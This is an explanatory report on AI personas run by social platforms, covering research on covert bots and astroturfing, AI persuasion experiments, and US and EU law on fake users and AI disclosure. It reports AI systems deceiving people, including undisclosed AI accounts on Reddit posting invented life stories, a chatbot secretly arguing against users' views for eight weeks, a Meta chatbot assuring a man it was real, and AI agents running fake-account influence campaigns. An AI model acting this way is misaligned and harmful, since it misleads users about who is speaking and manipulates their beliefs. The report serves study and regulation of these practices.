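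People in groups with 18 agents were less happy with the final description than people in groups with three. In groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance disappeared in groups with 18. Each group with 18 agents had only six people, and people have little at stake in naming an abstract shape. The experiment still gives a reason to tell people which voices are artificial, because they can't choose to resist AI influence if they don't know it's there.

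### Adding the missing side

A platform might notice that nearly everyone in a discussion takes the same side, and add labelled AI personas to argue the other. Supporters of this practice could say that the discussion was already misleading, because people choose whether to take part and those who feel outnumbered often stay quiet. A persona that voices the missing view could show these people that their view is acceptable. Readers may also learn from a persona that has no opinions of its own, because an argument can be good whoever makes it.

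*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,397 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. Three times during the chat, a bot compared the discussion with a list of arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts, picked one the group had missed and asked whether they had considered it.

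When the bot appeared as "Alex (AI Moderator)", groups mentioned an average of 16.6 different arguments, compared with 15.4 in groups without it. When it appeared as "Alex (AI Participant)", the increase in the number of arguments each person raised was not statistically significant. The bot did not make people contribute more equally. Both labelled versions were meant to raise people's ratings of how well the discussion represented different views, but they lowered those ratings.

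The case against adding personas is that people read discussions to learn what others think as well as to find arguments. Suppose 18 of 20 commenters on a town forum oppose a bypass, and the platform adds 16 labelled personas in favour so that the sides look even. A reader who notices only half the labels counts 18 opponents and 10 supporters, so opposition appears to be 64% when it is 90% among the people who commented. If 64% of the whole town opposes the bypass, the personas have made the impression more accurate, but only by luck. A platform rarely knows the true figure, so it would be inventing a balance. It would also be deciding which views deserve equal numbers, and giving them to a fringe theory would mislead readers badly.

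A single labelled moderator that lists missing arguments would avoid most of this problem, because it adds arguments without adding apparent supporters. Experiments by Vuk and colleagues support this option only modestly, since the difference between the labelled moderator and the labelled participant was too small to be sure of. The stronger reason to use one moderator is that 16 personas running on one model may provide little more information than one account, while looking like 16 more residents who want the road.

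## What research on covert bots and astroturfing shows

Governments, political campaigns and marketing firms have run fake accounts on social platforms for years, and researchers know far more about these accounts than about personas that a platform runs itself. Much of this is astroturfing, organised activity made to look like the spontaneous views of unconnected ordinary people. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because the "grassroots" support is fake.

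News coverage often fails to distinguish between the number of covert accounts, the reach of their posts and their effect on opinion. In August 2026 the social network X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted against American AI data centres. X did not say how many people saw those posts, so the operation's effect on opinion is unknown and may have been zero.

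### Counting the accounts

The most detailed count of an astroturfing operation comes from leaked emails. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. Government workers had sent the office copies of social media posts they had written to order, as proof of their work. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 such posts from the emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017).

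The emails showed that nearly all the posts came from government offices, with no sign of payment per post. Most people had believed that the government paid freelancers 50 cents a post to argue with its critics, which is why they called the writers the "50c party". King and colleagues looked for automation and concluded that people had written everything. About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to martyrs, and a random sample of 200 contained no arguments with critics. Many posts arrived in bursts, including 1,100 straight after riots in Xinjiang, which suggests that the aim was to distract people.

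King and colleagues then estimated how many such posts the government produced nationally. The archive held 30,215 posts from a single year. It also contained 202 accounts with ten followers or fewer that interacted with the district government's Weibo page. The researchers found 1,031 such accounts in the district, so they assumed that the true output was about five times what the archive held, or 154,216 posts. That is 0.531 posts per internet user. Applying this rate to the whole province gave 10.65 million posts, which they scaled up to 448 million for the country.

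Each step assumes that a larger area resembles a smaller one, and the study gives no margin of error for the estimate. The last two steps also use different figures for the province's internet users, about 20 million and then 14.68 million. Using either figure in both steps gives a national total of about 328 million. The claim that the government wrote 1 in every 178 posts on commercial sites also conflicts with the study's own figures, by which 212 million of the roughly 80 billion posts on those sites were fabricated, or 1 in 377. The study is good evidence that the operation produced a huge number of posts that made up a small share of the total, but its exact figures deserve little weight.

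Chinese users were poor at identifying government commentators, known as the 50c party. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to it. About 65% of these posts taunted foreign countries or argued about politics, and only 5% were cheerleading. The researchers identified a handful of the accused, including a comedian and a lawyer, and judged that none was likely to be a government commentator. Misplaced suspicion was therefore harming real users before language models could write a convincing post.

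### Why bot detectors miscount

Few researchers have a leaked archive, so most estimates rely on software that classifies accounts as human or automated. The share of accounts that a detector flags is not the share that are bots, because it misses some bots and flags some people:

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of accounts that are bots, s is the share of bots that the detector catches, and f is the share of people it wrongly flags. Solving for p gives p = (flagged share − f)/(s − f). The table applies this formula to a detector that catches 90% of bots and flags 6% of all accounts.

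| People wrongly flagged | True share of bots | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 84% |
| 3% | 3.4% | 52% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 6% | 0% | 0% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, more than four in five of the accounts flagged here would belong to people. High overall accuracy does not guarantee a good estimate of how common something is. King and colleagues point out that classifying every pair of countries as at peace in every year since the Second World War would be right about 99.9% of the time, but would give an estimate of zero wars.

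Missed bots, by contrast, make the count too low. If the detector caught only 20% of bots and wrongly flagged 1% of people, about 26% of accounts would have to be bots for it to flag 6%. Detectors learn from known bots, so they may well miss accounts whose posts come from a new language model. They also look for automation, so even a perfect bot detector would miss astroturfing done by people, as in Zhanggong.

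Another method is to look for signs that accounts are working together. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) studied a campaign by South Korea's National Intelligence Service during the 2012 presidential election in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*. A court case had revealed some of the accounts, which gave the researchers the verified examples that most studies lack. They used the patterns in these accounts to find another 921 suspected accounts.

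In their own summary, *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (GESIS, 2019), the researchers explain that a single account may reveal little, but a group of accounts that post the same tweet at the same time is much more suspicious. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) attribute such patterns partly to the fact that people hired to fake enthusiasm don't share their employer's goals, so they cut corners, for example by copying and pasting.

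Copied text will probably become a weaker sign that accounts share an operator, because AI models can now vary the wording. The accounts' timing and choice of targets may still reveal the connection.

### How far the posts travel

A few busy accounts can produce much of the traffic. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable websites between May 2016 and March 2017 for *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*. They ran a random sample of 915 accounts through Botometer, a bot-detection tool. It classed 6% of them as bots, and these accounts had posted 31% of the tweets. The 31% figure is therefore based on about 55 accounts.

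Bots were especially active in the first seconds after an article appeared, when a little attention may most affect how far it spreads. They also tended to mention people with large followings. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal voting. People retweeted bots as readily as they retweeted other people.

A 2018 study, *The spread of true and false news online*, seems to contradict this. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 chains of retweets for stories that fact-checkers had judged true, false or mixed. False stories travelled farther and faster than true ones, but bots sped up both equally, so the researchers concluded that people were responsible for the difference.

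Most of the conflict between the two studies arises because they asked different questions. Shao and colleagues measured how much of the traffic in unreliable articles came from bots, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues asked whether bots explained why false stories spread more than true ones. If bots supplied a third of the retweets of both kinds, they would add substantially to the traffic without explaining why false stories spread more. Shao and colleagues add that the other study covered only fact-checked stories and left out bots that re-shared links first posted by people. Some disagreement remains, because Shao and colleagues found that bots increased human sharing of unreliable articles but not of articles by fact-checkers. However, fact-checks may spread differently from ordinary true news stories.

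Retweet counts don't measure how many people read or believed a post. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues came closer to measuring exposure to Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users and worked out which Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed. Exposure was heavily concentrated in a small group, mostly strong Republicans. In the month before the election, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

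### Whether anyone changes their mind

Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people more than once in 2016 and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is good evidence against a large effect among ordinary Twitter users. It can't rule out a small one, and it doesn't cover Facebook or Instagram, where the same Russian organisation was active.

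AI models are much better at arguing than those accounts were. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI reliably out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers. The advantage seemed to come from producing large amounts of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A persona's two-line comment under a photograph would use little of this advantage.

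Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit's r/changemyview without telling its members. People there post an opinion, invite challenges and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Over four months from November 2024, the researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some comments described invented experiences, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also had some replies tailored to traits, such as age and politics, that another model had guessed from the recipient's earlier posts.

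The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. Members were furious, Reddit condemned it, and the university issued a warning to the lead researcher. The team never formally published the work, but a draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, and that no member had voiced suspicion that AI was writing comments.

The comparison with people is shaky, because human members chose which posts to answer. Members may also award deltas partly out of courtesy, and nobody checked whether the changes of mind lasted. The forum's members had asked for counterarguments, which made them unusually easy to persuade. Still, the accounts told false life stories in public threads, as some platform-operated personas do. The draft is modest evidence that such accounts can persuade people who want to hear counterarguments, and somewhat better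 evidence that they can go unnoticed.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A far more careful experiment found a much smaller effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

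Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to make its argument. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to the service. But even the people who did encounter the argument barely changed their views. Their estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert conversations contained a median of only 54 words in sentences that named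 the policy, compared with 212 in the open one, so people may have seen too little of the argument to be persuaded.

Covert persuasion also had a downside for the operator, because people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it just as much during the experiment. Clumsier efforts can be obvious to everyone, as in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

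Of these studies, the one by Velez and colleagues comes closest to a platform steering its users through its own AI, because the researchers controlled both the service and the chatbot. But the conversations were private, and participants knew that they were talking to AI, that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. They saw no AI posing as a parent, no like counts and no threads of strangers agreeing. Velez and colleagues did not train their model to persuade, but they note that a determined company could.

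Knowing that a speaker is an AI may not do much to protect people from being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. The result may not carry over to social platforms, since few people have strong feelings about exercise times and a reader scrolling past a comment isn't in a debate. It is still evidence against assuming that labeling a persona as AI makes it less persuasive.

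### Fake accounts run by AI agents

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok (summarised in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). American officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. These networks are closer than older botnets to the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warned about.

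The most detailed case is IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv that bought 10,000 accounts and gave AI agents control of them, though only about 1,000 worked. The agents posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and left comments to boost engagement. A co-founder said that the agents were not very successful and that the project was defensive research rather than an influence campaign. This is weak evidence of failure, because a company accused of manipulating an election debate has a reason to play down its results, but the number of accounts is not evidence of success either.

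OpenAI can see more of some operations because it can read what their operators type into ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations it had banned. Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for OpenAI, said at the time that AI helped with volume and translation but not distribution, according to LAist.

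Influence operations still had trouble reaching people in October 2026, when OpenAI described Russian and Iranian campaigns that had used ChatGPT. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Reports that the operators wrote to their bosses with ChatGPT described news coverage and a response from a member of the European Parliament. The operators may have exaggerated, but OpenAI looked into the claims separately.

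Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power has not carried over to the real world, based on the gap between experimental results and actual events. That is a fair reading of the visible evidence, but a successful covert campaign would be hard to see, and researchers have seldom been able to compare people who encountered covert accounts with similar people who didn't.

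### How far the comparison holds

Platform-operated personas differ from covert accounts in four ways that affect how much of this research applies to them.

AI users run by platforms often carry a label. The Russian accounts and the Zurich commenters depended on readers not knowing what they were, but readers of Meta's characters could find out from the profile. A label may still not reveal coordination between accounts, which Malkamäki and colleagues treat as a separate distortion from a false identity. Twenty personas could each carry an accurate AI label without any sign that they were all following one instruction about what to praise.

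Platform-run AI users also have no need to evade detection. IntelEye lost the use of about nine in ten of its accounts, and a covert operator who wants to keep an account has to limit what that account does. A platform can run a persona for years, long enough for it to build up a history and regular readers.

The company also controls the ranking system, so its personas don't have to struggle for an audience. Of the four differences, this one most limits how far the studies of covert accounts apply to company-run personas, because their reassuring results are partly due to covert accounts failing to reach people.

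A platform that runs AI users usually wants to increase engagement rather than change opinions. This makes a deliberate political campaign less likely, but also makes political attitudes a poor measure of harm. Someone may see ten AI personas praise a proposed bypass and wrongly conclude that the town supports it, yet still oppose it. A survey that asked only for their own opinion of the bypass would miss this false belief.

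| Finding about covert accounts | Does it apply to platform-operated personas? |
|---|---|
| Fabricated posts were a small share of the total in China (King and colleagues) | No. The company decides how many personas to run |
| Detection errors distort counts of bots | Yes for outsiders. The company has its own list |
| Coordination gives groups of accounts away (Keller and colleagues) | Only partly. Personas needn't copy text, and the company holds most of the data |
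| A few accounts can supply much of the traffic, and people share what they post (Shao and colleagues) | Probably, if the personas post often and the ranking system favours them |
| Russian posts reached few people and were a small part of their feeds (Eady and colleagues) | No. A platform can choose a persona's audience |
| Exposure to those posts had no detectable effect on attitudes or votes (Eady and colleagues) | Partly. It suggests that brief political posts seldom change minds, but not what heavy exposure would do |
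| AI comments with invented life stories persuaded forum members (Zurich) | Possibly for unlabelled personas in debates, on weak evidence |
| Covert steering by a chatbot had little effect (Velez and colleagues) | Largely for private chats with an assistant. Public threads are untested |

The comparison therefore gives some reassurance about political persuasion but very little about reach. The experiments on fake votes and the simulations of the spiral of silence are more directly relevant to popularity counts and apparent consensus.

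### What nobody has measured

Researchers have measured some effects of Weibo's Comment Robert, including the extra comments and likes its replies attract, and have analysed the tone of its conversations. There is no comparable public evidence on whether it or any other platform-run account changes what people believe. Nobody has measured whether such accounts lead readers to overestimate a post's popularity or how many people agree with it.

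No company has published how often its personas appear in people's feeds compared with similar human accounts, or what share of the comments people read comes from them. No one has tested how many readers notice a persona's label in an ordinary feed and still remember a week later that its post came from an AI. Nor has anyone measured spillover from platform-run personas.

A platform could answer most of these questions by hiding its personas from a random group of users for a few months, then surveying that group and everyone else. It would also have to compare how people treated one another, because a user who never sees a persona can still meet others who have grown suspicious. Hiding the personas from some entire communities, such as certain hobby groups, would avoid much of that problem. Outside researchers can't run either experiment without the platform's help.

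## When a platform's invented users are unlawful deception

Nobody has measured how often platform-run personas mislead people, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case without that figure. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a practice can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead people, even if it has not yet misled anyone. The FTC has used the act against several companies that invented users or messages, and in each case the fakes led people towards a payment page. The law is much harder to apply to a free social network, because it has no such page.

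### The deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a letter to Congress. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions.

1. It involves a statement, an omission or some other conduct that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choices or conduct regarding a product or service.

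Under the second condition, companies aren't liable for far-fetched misunderstandings. In the letter's example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who sells it isn't deceiving them. If a practice targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

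A disclosure doesn't automatically prevent deception, because the FTC judges the overall impression. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline. A seller whose first contact with a customer is deceptive may still be breaking the law, even if it tells the truth later.

Most arguments about AI users would be about materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it infers materiality when it has evidence that a company meant to imply something false. In other cases it may need evidence that the claim matters to people, such as a reliable survey. It doesn't have to show harm separately, because it counts people as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception.

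### Invented admirers

JDI Dating, a company based in England, ran 18 dating websites. According to the FTC (2014), people who created a free profile soon received messages from members who seemed to live nearby and want to meet them. They couldn't reply without a subscription, which cost $10 to $30 a month. Almost all of these messages came from "Virtual Cupids", computer-generated profiles with photographs and personal details.

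JDI marked each fake Virtual Cupid profile with a small logo made of the letters V and C, but the FTC noted in a blog post that the only explanation of the logo was on a terms and conditions page. ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles* adds that, according to the lawsuit, people often couldn't see the logo without a paid membership. Some users would therefore have had to subscribe before they could discover that the profiles were fake.

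JDI agreed to pay $616,165, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle charges that also covered unauthorised subscription renewals. The settlement required JDI to tell potential members clearly that they would receive messages from virtual profiles that were not real people, but it did not ban those profiles. This suggests that the FTC objected to the concealment rather than to the invented members.

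Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, had its staff impersonate women. JD Supra's *One Less Regulator Affair* reports that they created 24,414 "engager profiles". Some reused photographs of inactive members, with the faces cropped out or hidden, according to *$17.5 million settlement with owner of AshleyMadison.com* (2016). Men with free accounts paid to write to these fake profiles. The site advertised "thousands of women" in each user's city, although the FTC says that men held about 16 million of its 19 million American profiles.

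According to the complaint, as described in Inside Privacy's *Ashley Madison Settles Data Security and Deception Charges*, users had no way to tell the site's fake profiles of women from real ones. The site's operators paid $1.6 million to the FTC and several states in 2016. Much of the case concerned a huge data breach, so the settlement is a poor measure of the penalty for fake profiles alone. The case shows that the FTC objects to fake users whether software or an employee writes their messages.

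### Invented friends

The next two cases involved fake messages with no profile attached. NGL, short for "not gonna lie", let people post a prompt on social media and receive anonymous answers from friends. According to the FTC, the app attracted little interest at first, so in 2022 the company began sending computer-generated answers itself, including "are you straight?" and "I know what you did".

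A button labeled "Who sent this?" appeared beneath each message and led to a subscription costing up to $9.99 a week. Subscribers received only hints, such as the sender's type of phone. NGL did not disclose that it had written some of the messages itself. The FTC alleges that NGL's product lead summed up the reaction as "Lol suckers" when customers complained.

NGL and two of its founders agreed in 2024 to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The settlement also prohibits them from misrepresenting who sent a message on any app. The case also included charges about children's privacy and false claims about NGL's AI moderation, so the penalty was only partly for the fake messages.

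Sendit, a similar app popular with teenagers, allegedly did the same on a much larger scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) accuses the app's owner, Iconic Hearts, of sending about 279 million fake messages between 2021 and 2024. The company allegedly chose them from more than 175 stock messages, including "I like you guess who it is" and "whos ur crush?"

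In one example from the complaint, a user shared a Sendit prompt that no real person could see but still received replies, including "your smile is cute". The user then paid for hints about who had sent three of these messages, and was told each time that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone. Sendit's subscription cost up to $9.99 a week, and revealing a real sender's name generally cost another $29.99. According to the complaint, the fake messages had no label until around late 2024.

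Apple threatened to remove Sendit from its app store in February 2022. The complaint alleges that Hunter Rice, the chief executive, responded by falsely assuring Apple that real humans would send all the messages.

Iconic Hearts moved to dismiss the FTC's lawsuit, arguing that the agency had copied allegations from the NGL case without showing that Sendit sent fake messages to children under 13, according to MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026). MLex's *Sendit messaging app files reply* (2026) reports that the company was still seeking dismissal in March 2026.

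JDI, Ashley Madison and NGL all settled, so these cases are better evidence of what the FTC considers deceptive than of what a court would decide. Their facts are also unusually simple. The companies made people believe a particular person was interested in them, then charged for a chance to answer or identify that person.

### When someone else made the fakes

Match.com's case was different because the company had not created the fake accounts. *Match.com Used Scammers' Profiles to Trick Its Dating Service Users, FTC Says* (Roberts, 2019) describes the FTC's claim that Match used messages from probable scammers to sell subscriptions. Free users received advertisements such as "You just caught his eye" and had to subscribe to read the message. Match allegedly kept the same scammers from reaching paying members.

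PPC Land's *Match Group settles FTC charges for $14 million over deceptive dating practices* reports that people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving such advertisements between June 2016 and May 2018. Some of them would probably have subscribed anyway, so not all of these sales can be attributed to the scammers' messages. The different treatment of free and paying users is more damaging, because it suggests that Match recognised the risk and protected only paying users.

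In 2022 a judge dismissed much of the FTC's suit against Match Group under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to *Match Group to pay millions in FTC settlement over fake ads* (2025). This law generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provides. Match Group called the remaining claims outdated. It paid $14 million in 2025 to settle and admitted no liability.

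Section 230 would probably protect a company much less if it runs its own AI users. Match could point to the scammers who wrote the messages, but a platform that designs a persona, runs the model behind it and publishes the results has no outside author to blame. User-made characters are a harder case because the user and the platform share responsibility for them.

### Fake influence

Devumi, a small company with an office in Florida, sold more than 200 million fake followers to customers who wanted to seem more influential. In 2019 it agreed to a $2.5 million settlement of the FTC's first complaint about the sale of fake followers, views and likes.

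In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule on fake reviews and testimonials that also covers "fake indicators of social media influence". The term includes followers, likes, views and comments from bots or accounts with no real individual behind them. The rule prohibits anyone from selling, distributing, buying or procuring these indicators if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake. It applies only if the indicators misrepresent someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose or, in the case of a seller, could be used to do so.

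A like from an AI persona fits the definition of a fake indicator well, but it is less clear whether the platform has done something the rule prohibits.

Suppose a photo app's personas like a clothing brand's posts. The app has arguably distributed fake likes that the brand could use to look more popular than it is. If the personas like a teenager's picture of a cat, the likes probably have no commercial purpose. If they follow one another so that each looks popular, the app has neither sold followers nor bought them from anyone else. The FTC could argue that a company "procures" followers when it makes them itself, but the rule seems to have been aimed at sellers like Devumi and their customers.

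The rule's section on testimonials may be more useful, because it prohibits businesses from writing testimonials in the names of people who don't exist. A persona presented as a real mother who recommends a brand of cough medicine could violate this section even if she has no followers.

The distinction affects the penalty because companies that knowingly break an FTC rule can face civil penalties for a first offence, while those that break only the broad ban on deception generally cannot. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation in its case against Sendit, where it seeks penalties under a children's privacy rule. The FTC would have to rely on the 1983 test for likes that fall outside the rule on fake influence.

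### When nobody pays to reply

A free social network would have a weak defense if it argued that its personas can't deceive consumers because nobody buys anything from them. The deception test covers choices about using a service as well as decisions to buy one, and the FTC has long applied it to free services. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that included deceiving users about their privacy.

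Supporters of stricter enforcement argue that users of free networks exchange their attention and personal data for access. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites an earlier holding that the alleged exchange of personal data for the use of Facebook and Instagram is Meta's "primary trade or commerce". The court adds that advertising brought in "substantially all" of Meta's revenue in 2024, and that Meta must maintain or increase users and engagement to sustain that revenue.

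That case concerns state laws and claims about whether Meta's platforms harm young people, and it does not address AI users. It helps establish that running a free network is commerce, but not that a persona on the network is deceptive.

The messaging apps are some evidence that companies use fake people to get attention as well as money. Iconic Hearts allegedly called its fake messages "engagement posts" and used them to increase both activity and subscriptions on Sendit. One of NGL's founders said that people shared the app's link every day even though "all they get is fake questions". On a free network, a persona's comment on a lonely user's post could likewise bring that user back to see more advertisements.

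The platform's best defence is that its personas don't deceive anyone about anything material. If every post says in plain words that an AI wrote it, there may be no false impression. Meta's profile label for its 2023 characters was clearer than JDI's logo, but people who saw only an unmarked post would not have seen the label.

Even if some readers are misled, the platform can argue that they would have behaved the same way if they had known the truth. Human and bot comments had similar effects on Weibo, which partly supports this argument, but Weibo's bot was not posing as an ordinary user with a family. The anger at Meta's characters in January 2025 shows that people disliked them, but the FTC would need to show a likely effect on what people do.

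A platform could test this by telling a random half of its users which accounts were AI and measuring whether they read, replied or stayed less than the other half. If they behaved the same, the platform would have good evidence that the deception was immaterial. If they used the network less and the company then chose weaker labels, the FTC could hardly ask for better evidence of the opposite. (Some newer laws avoid the question by requiring companies to disclose AI whether or not disclosure would change anyone's behaviour.)

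The table applies the 1983 test to AI users on a free network. The answers are judgments, not court rulings.

| What the platform does | Likely to mislead reasonable users? | Material? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an alien character with an AI label on every post | No | The question doesn't arise |
| Runs an invented parent with a label only on the profile | Possibly, if they see only the posts | Uncertain without evidence about users' behaviour |
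| Runs an invented parent with no label | Yes | Probably, if the company meant the parent to pass as real |
| Lets a labelled persona tell users that it is a real person | Yes, if they could reasonably believe it | Presumed, because the claim is express |
| Has an unlabelled persona praise an advertiser's product | Yes | Yes, because it may affect what people buy |

The fourth row resembles the case of Big sis Billie, the Meta chatbot that assured a confused man it was real. Meta could point to its notice that AI had generated the messages, but a user could reasonably trust a direct answer more than a notice that had scrolled off the screen. The user paid nothing for the conversation, which shows that payment is a poor guide to how serious a deception is.

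Free speech is a further obstacle. The FTC can regulate misleading commercial speech, which broadly means speech that promotes a product or service. Its policy on advertisements disguised as other content covers only speech of this kind (FTC, 2016). An invented parent's recommendation of a pushchair would probably count as commercial speech, but the same persona's post about a school dance might not. The FTC could still argue that the company published the post to promote its own network.

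### Harm to people who weren't deceived

The deception test also leaves out some of the people whom personas can harm. For example, a real parent may get fewer replies because other users suspect she is an AI. She hasn't been misled, so a test about misleading consumers doesn't easily cover her.

The law's separate ban on unfair practices could fit her case better. According to the Justice Department's complaint against Sendit, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The real parent can't avoid the suspicion, but a few missing replies may not count as a substantial injury. In the Sendit case, the department could point to children and parents who had lost money.

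Advertisers might have a simpler complaint, because they do pay. If a platform counts its own personas in the audience it sells them, it misrepresents what they are buying.

### The nearest European rule

European Union consumer law addresses the problem more directly in some ways. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans a list of practices that are always considered unfair, including a trader falsely representing itself as a consumer. A regulator who proves that a company did this doesn't have to prove that it affected anyone's decisions.

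An unlabelled "mother of two" whose posts come from the network's owner fits this description fairly well, but a clearly labelled one doesn't. The company could reply that the directive covers only practices connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and that a story about the school run doesn't promote one. A regulator could answer that the network is the product and that the story keeps people using it.

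The European Commission defines a consumer's decision broadly. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, it includes continuing to scroll through a feed and viewing advertisements, so it largely accepts that attention can matter even when consumers spend no money. But the guidance doesn't bind courts.

Since 2022, the EU has also prohibited false "social endorsements" used to promote products. The ban covers companies that submit false endorsements themselves or pay others to do so. In the United States, a platform whose personas liked an advertiser's products might argue that it had neither bought nor sold the likes. That argument would be harder to make in the EU because the ban also covers endorsements a company submits itself.

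## Disclosure duties and whether labels work

A regulator that uses consumer law against a company over an invented user has to show that the company gave people a false impression. Regulators have much less to prove under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, because it requires companies to disclose AI in certain situations whether or not anyone was fooled.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Several of the answers below come from the guidelines rather than the Act, so a court could reject them.

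A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a hobby forum with a turnover of €100,000 could be fined at most €3,000.

### Who has to disclose

The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name, free or for payment. Providers must design any system that talks to people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, and must add hidden marks to AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for purposes that aren't purely personal. Deployers must put visible labels on deep fakes and on some texts about public affairs.

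The EU's AI Act is stricter about a platform's own AI personas than about the third-party bots it hosts. A platform that builds a persona and posts as it is both a provider and a deployer under the Act, and an American or Chinese company has the same duties if it directs the persona's output at people in the EU. A platform that only hosts other people's AI content is neither. The European Commission encourages hosts to preserve the marks and labels others have added, but Article 50 doesn't require it.

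It also largely settles who is responsible for user-made characters. Someone who creates a sarcastic travel-guide character for fun is acting privately, so they have no duties as a deployer. The platform whose system generates the character's words is still the provider and must make sure that people who chat with the character know they are talking to an AI. A clothing brand that runs an AI influencer is acting professionally, so the brand itself must label the influencer's realistic pictures.

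The Act doesn't cover AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the one on Reddit's r/changemyview might therefore fall outside Article 50, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply. A platform that tested an undisclosed persona on its users while also using it to make threads livelier could not claim the exemption, because research would not be the only purpose.

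### What counts as direct interaction

The guidelines list "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. These bots interact with people in the Commission's sense because they take in what a person writes and respond to it. One question and one answer are enough, even if the bot starts the exchange. An uninvited comment like those Comment Robert leaves on Weibo could therefore count as interaction if a European network's bot posted it.

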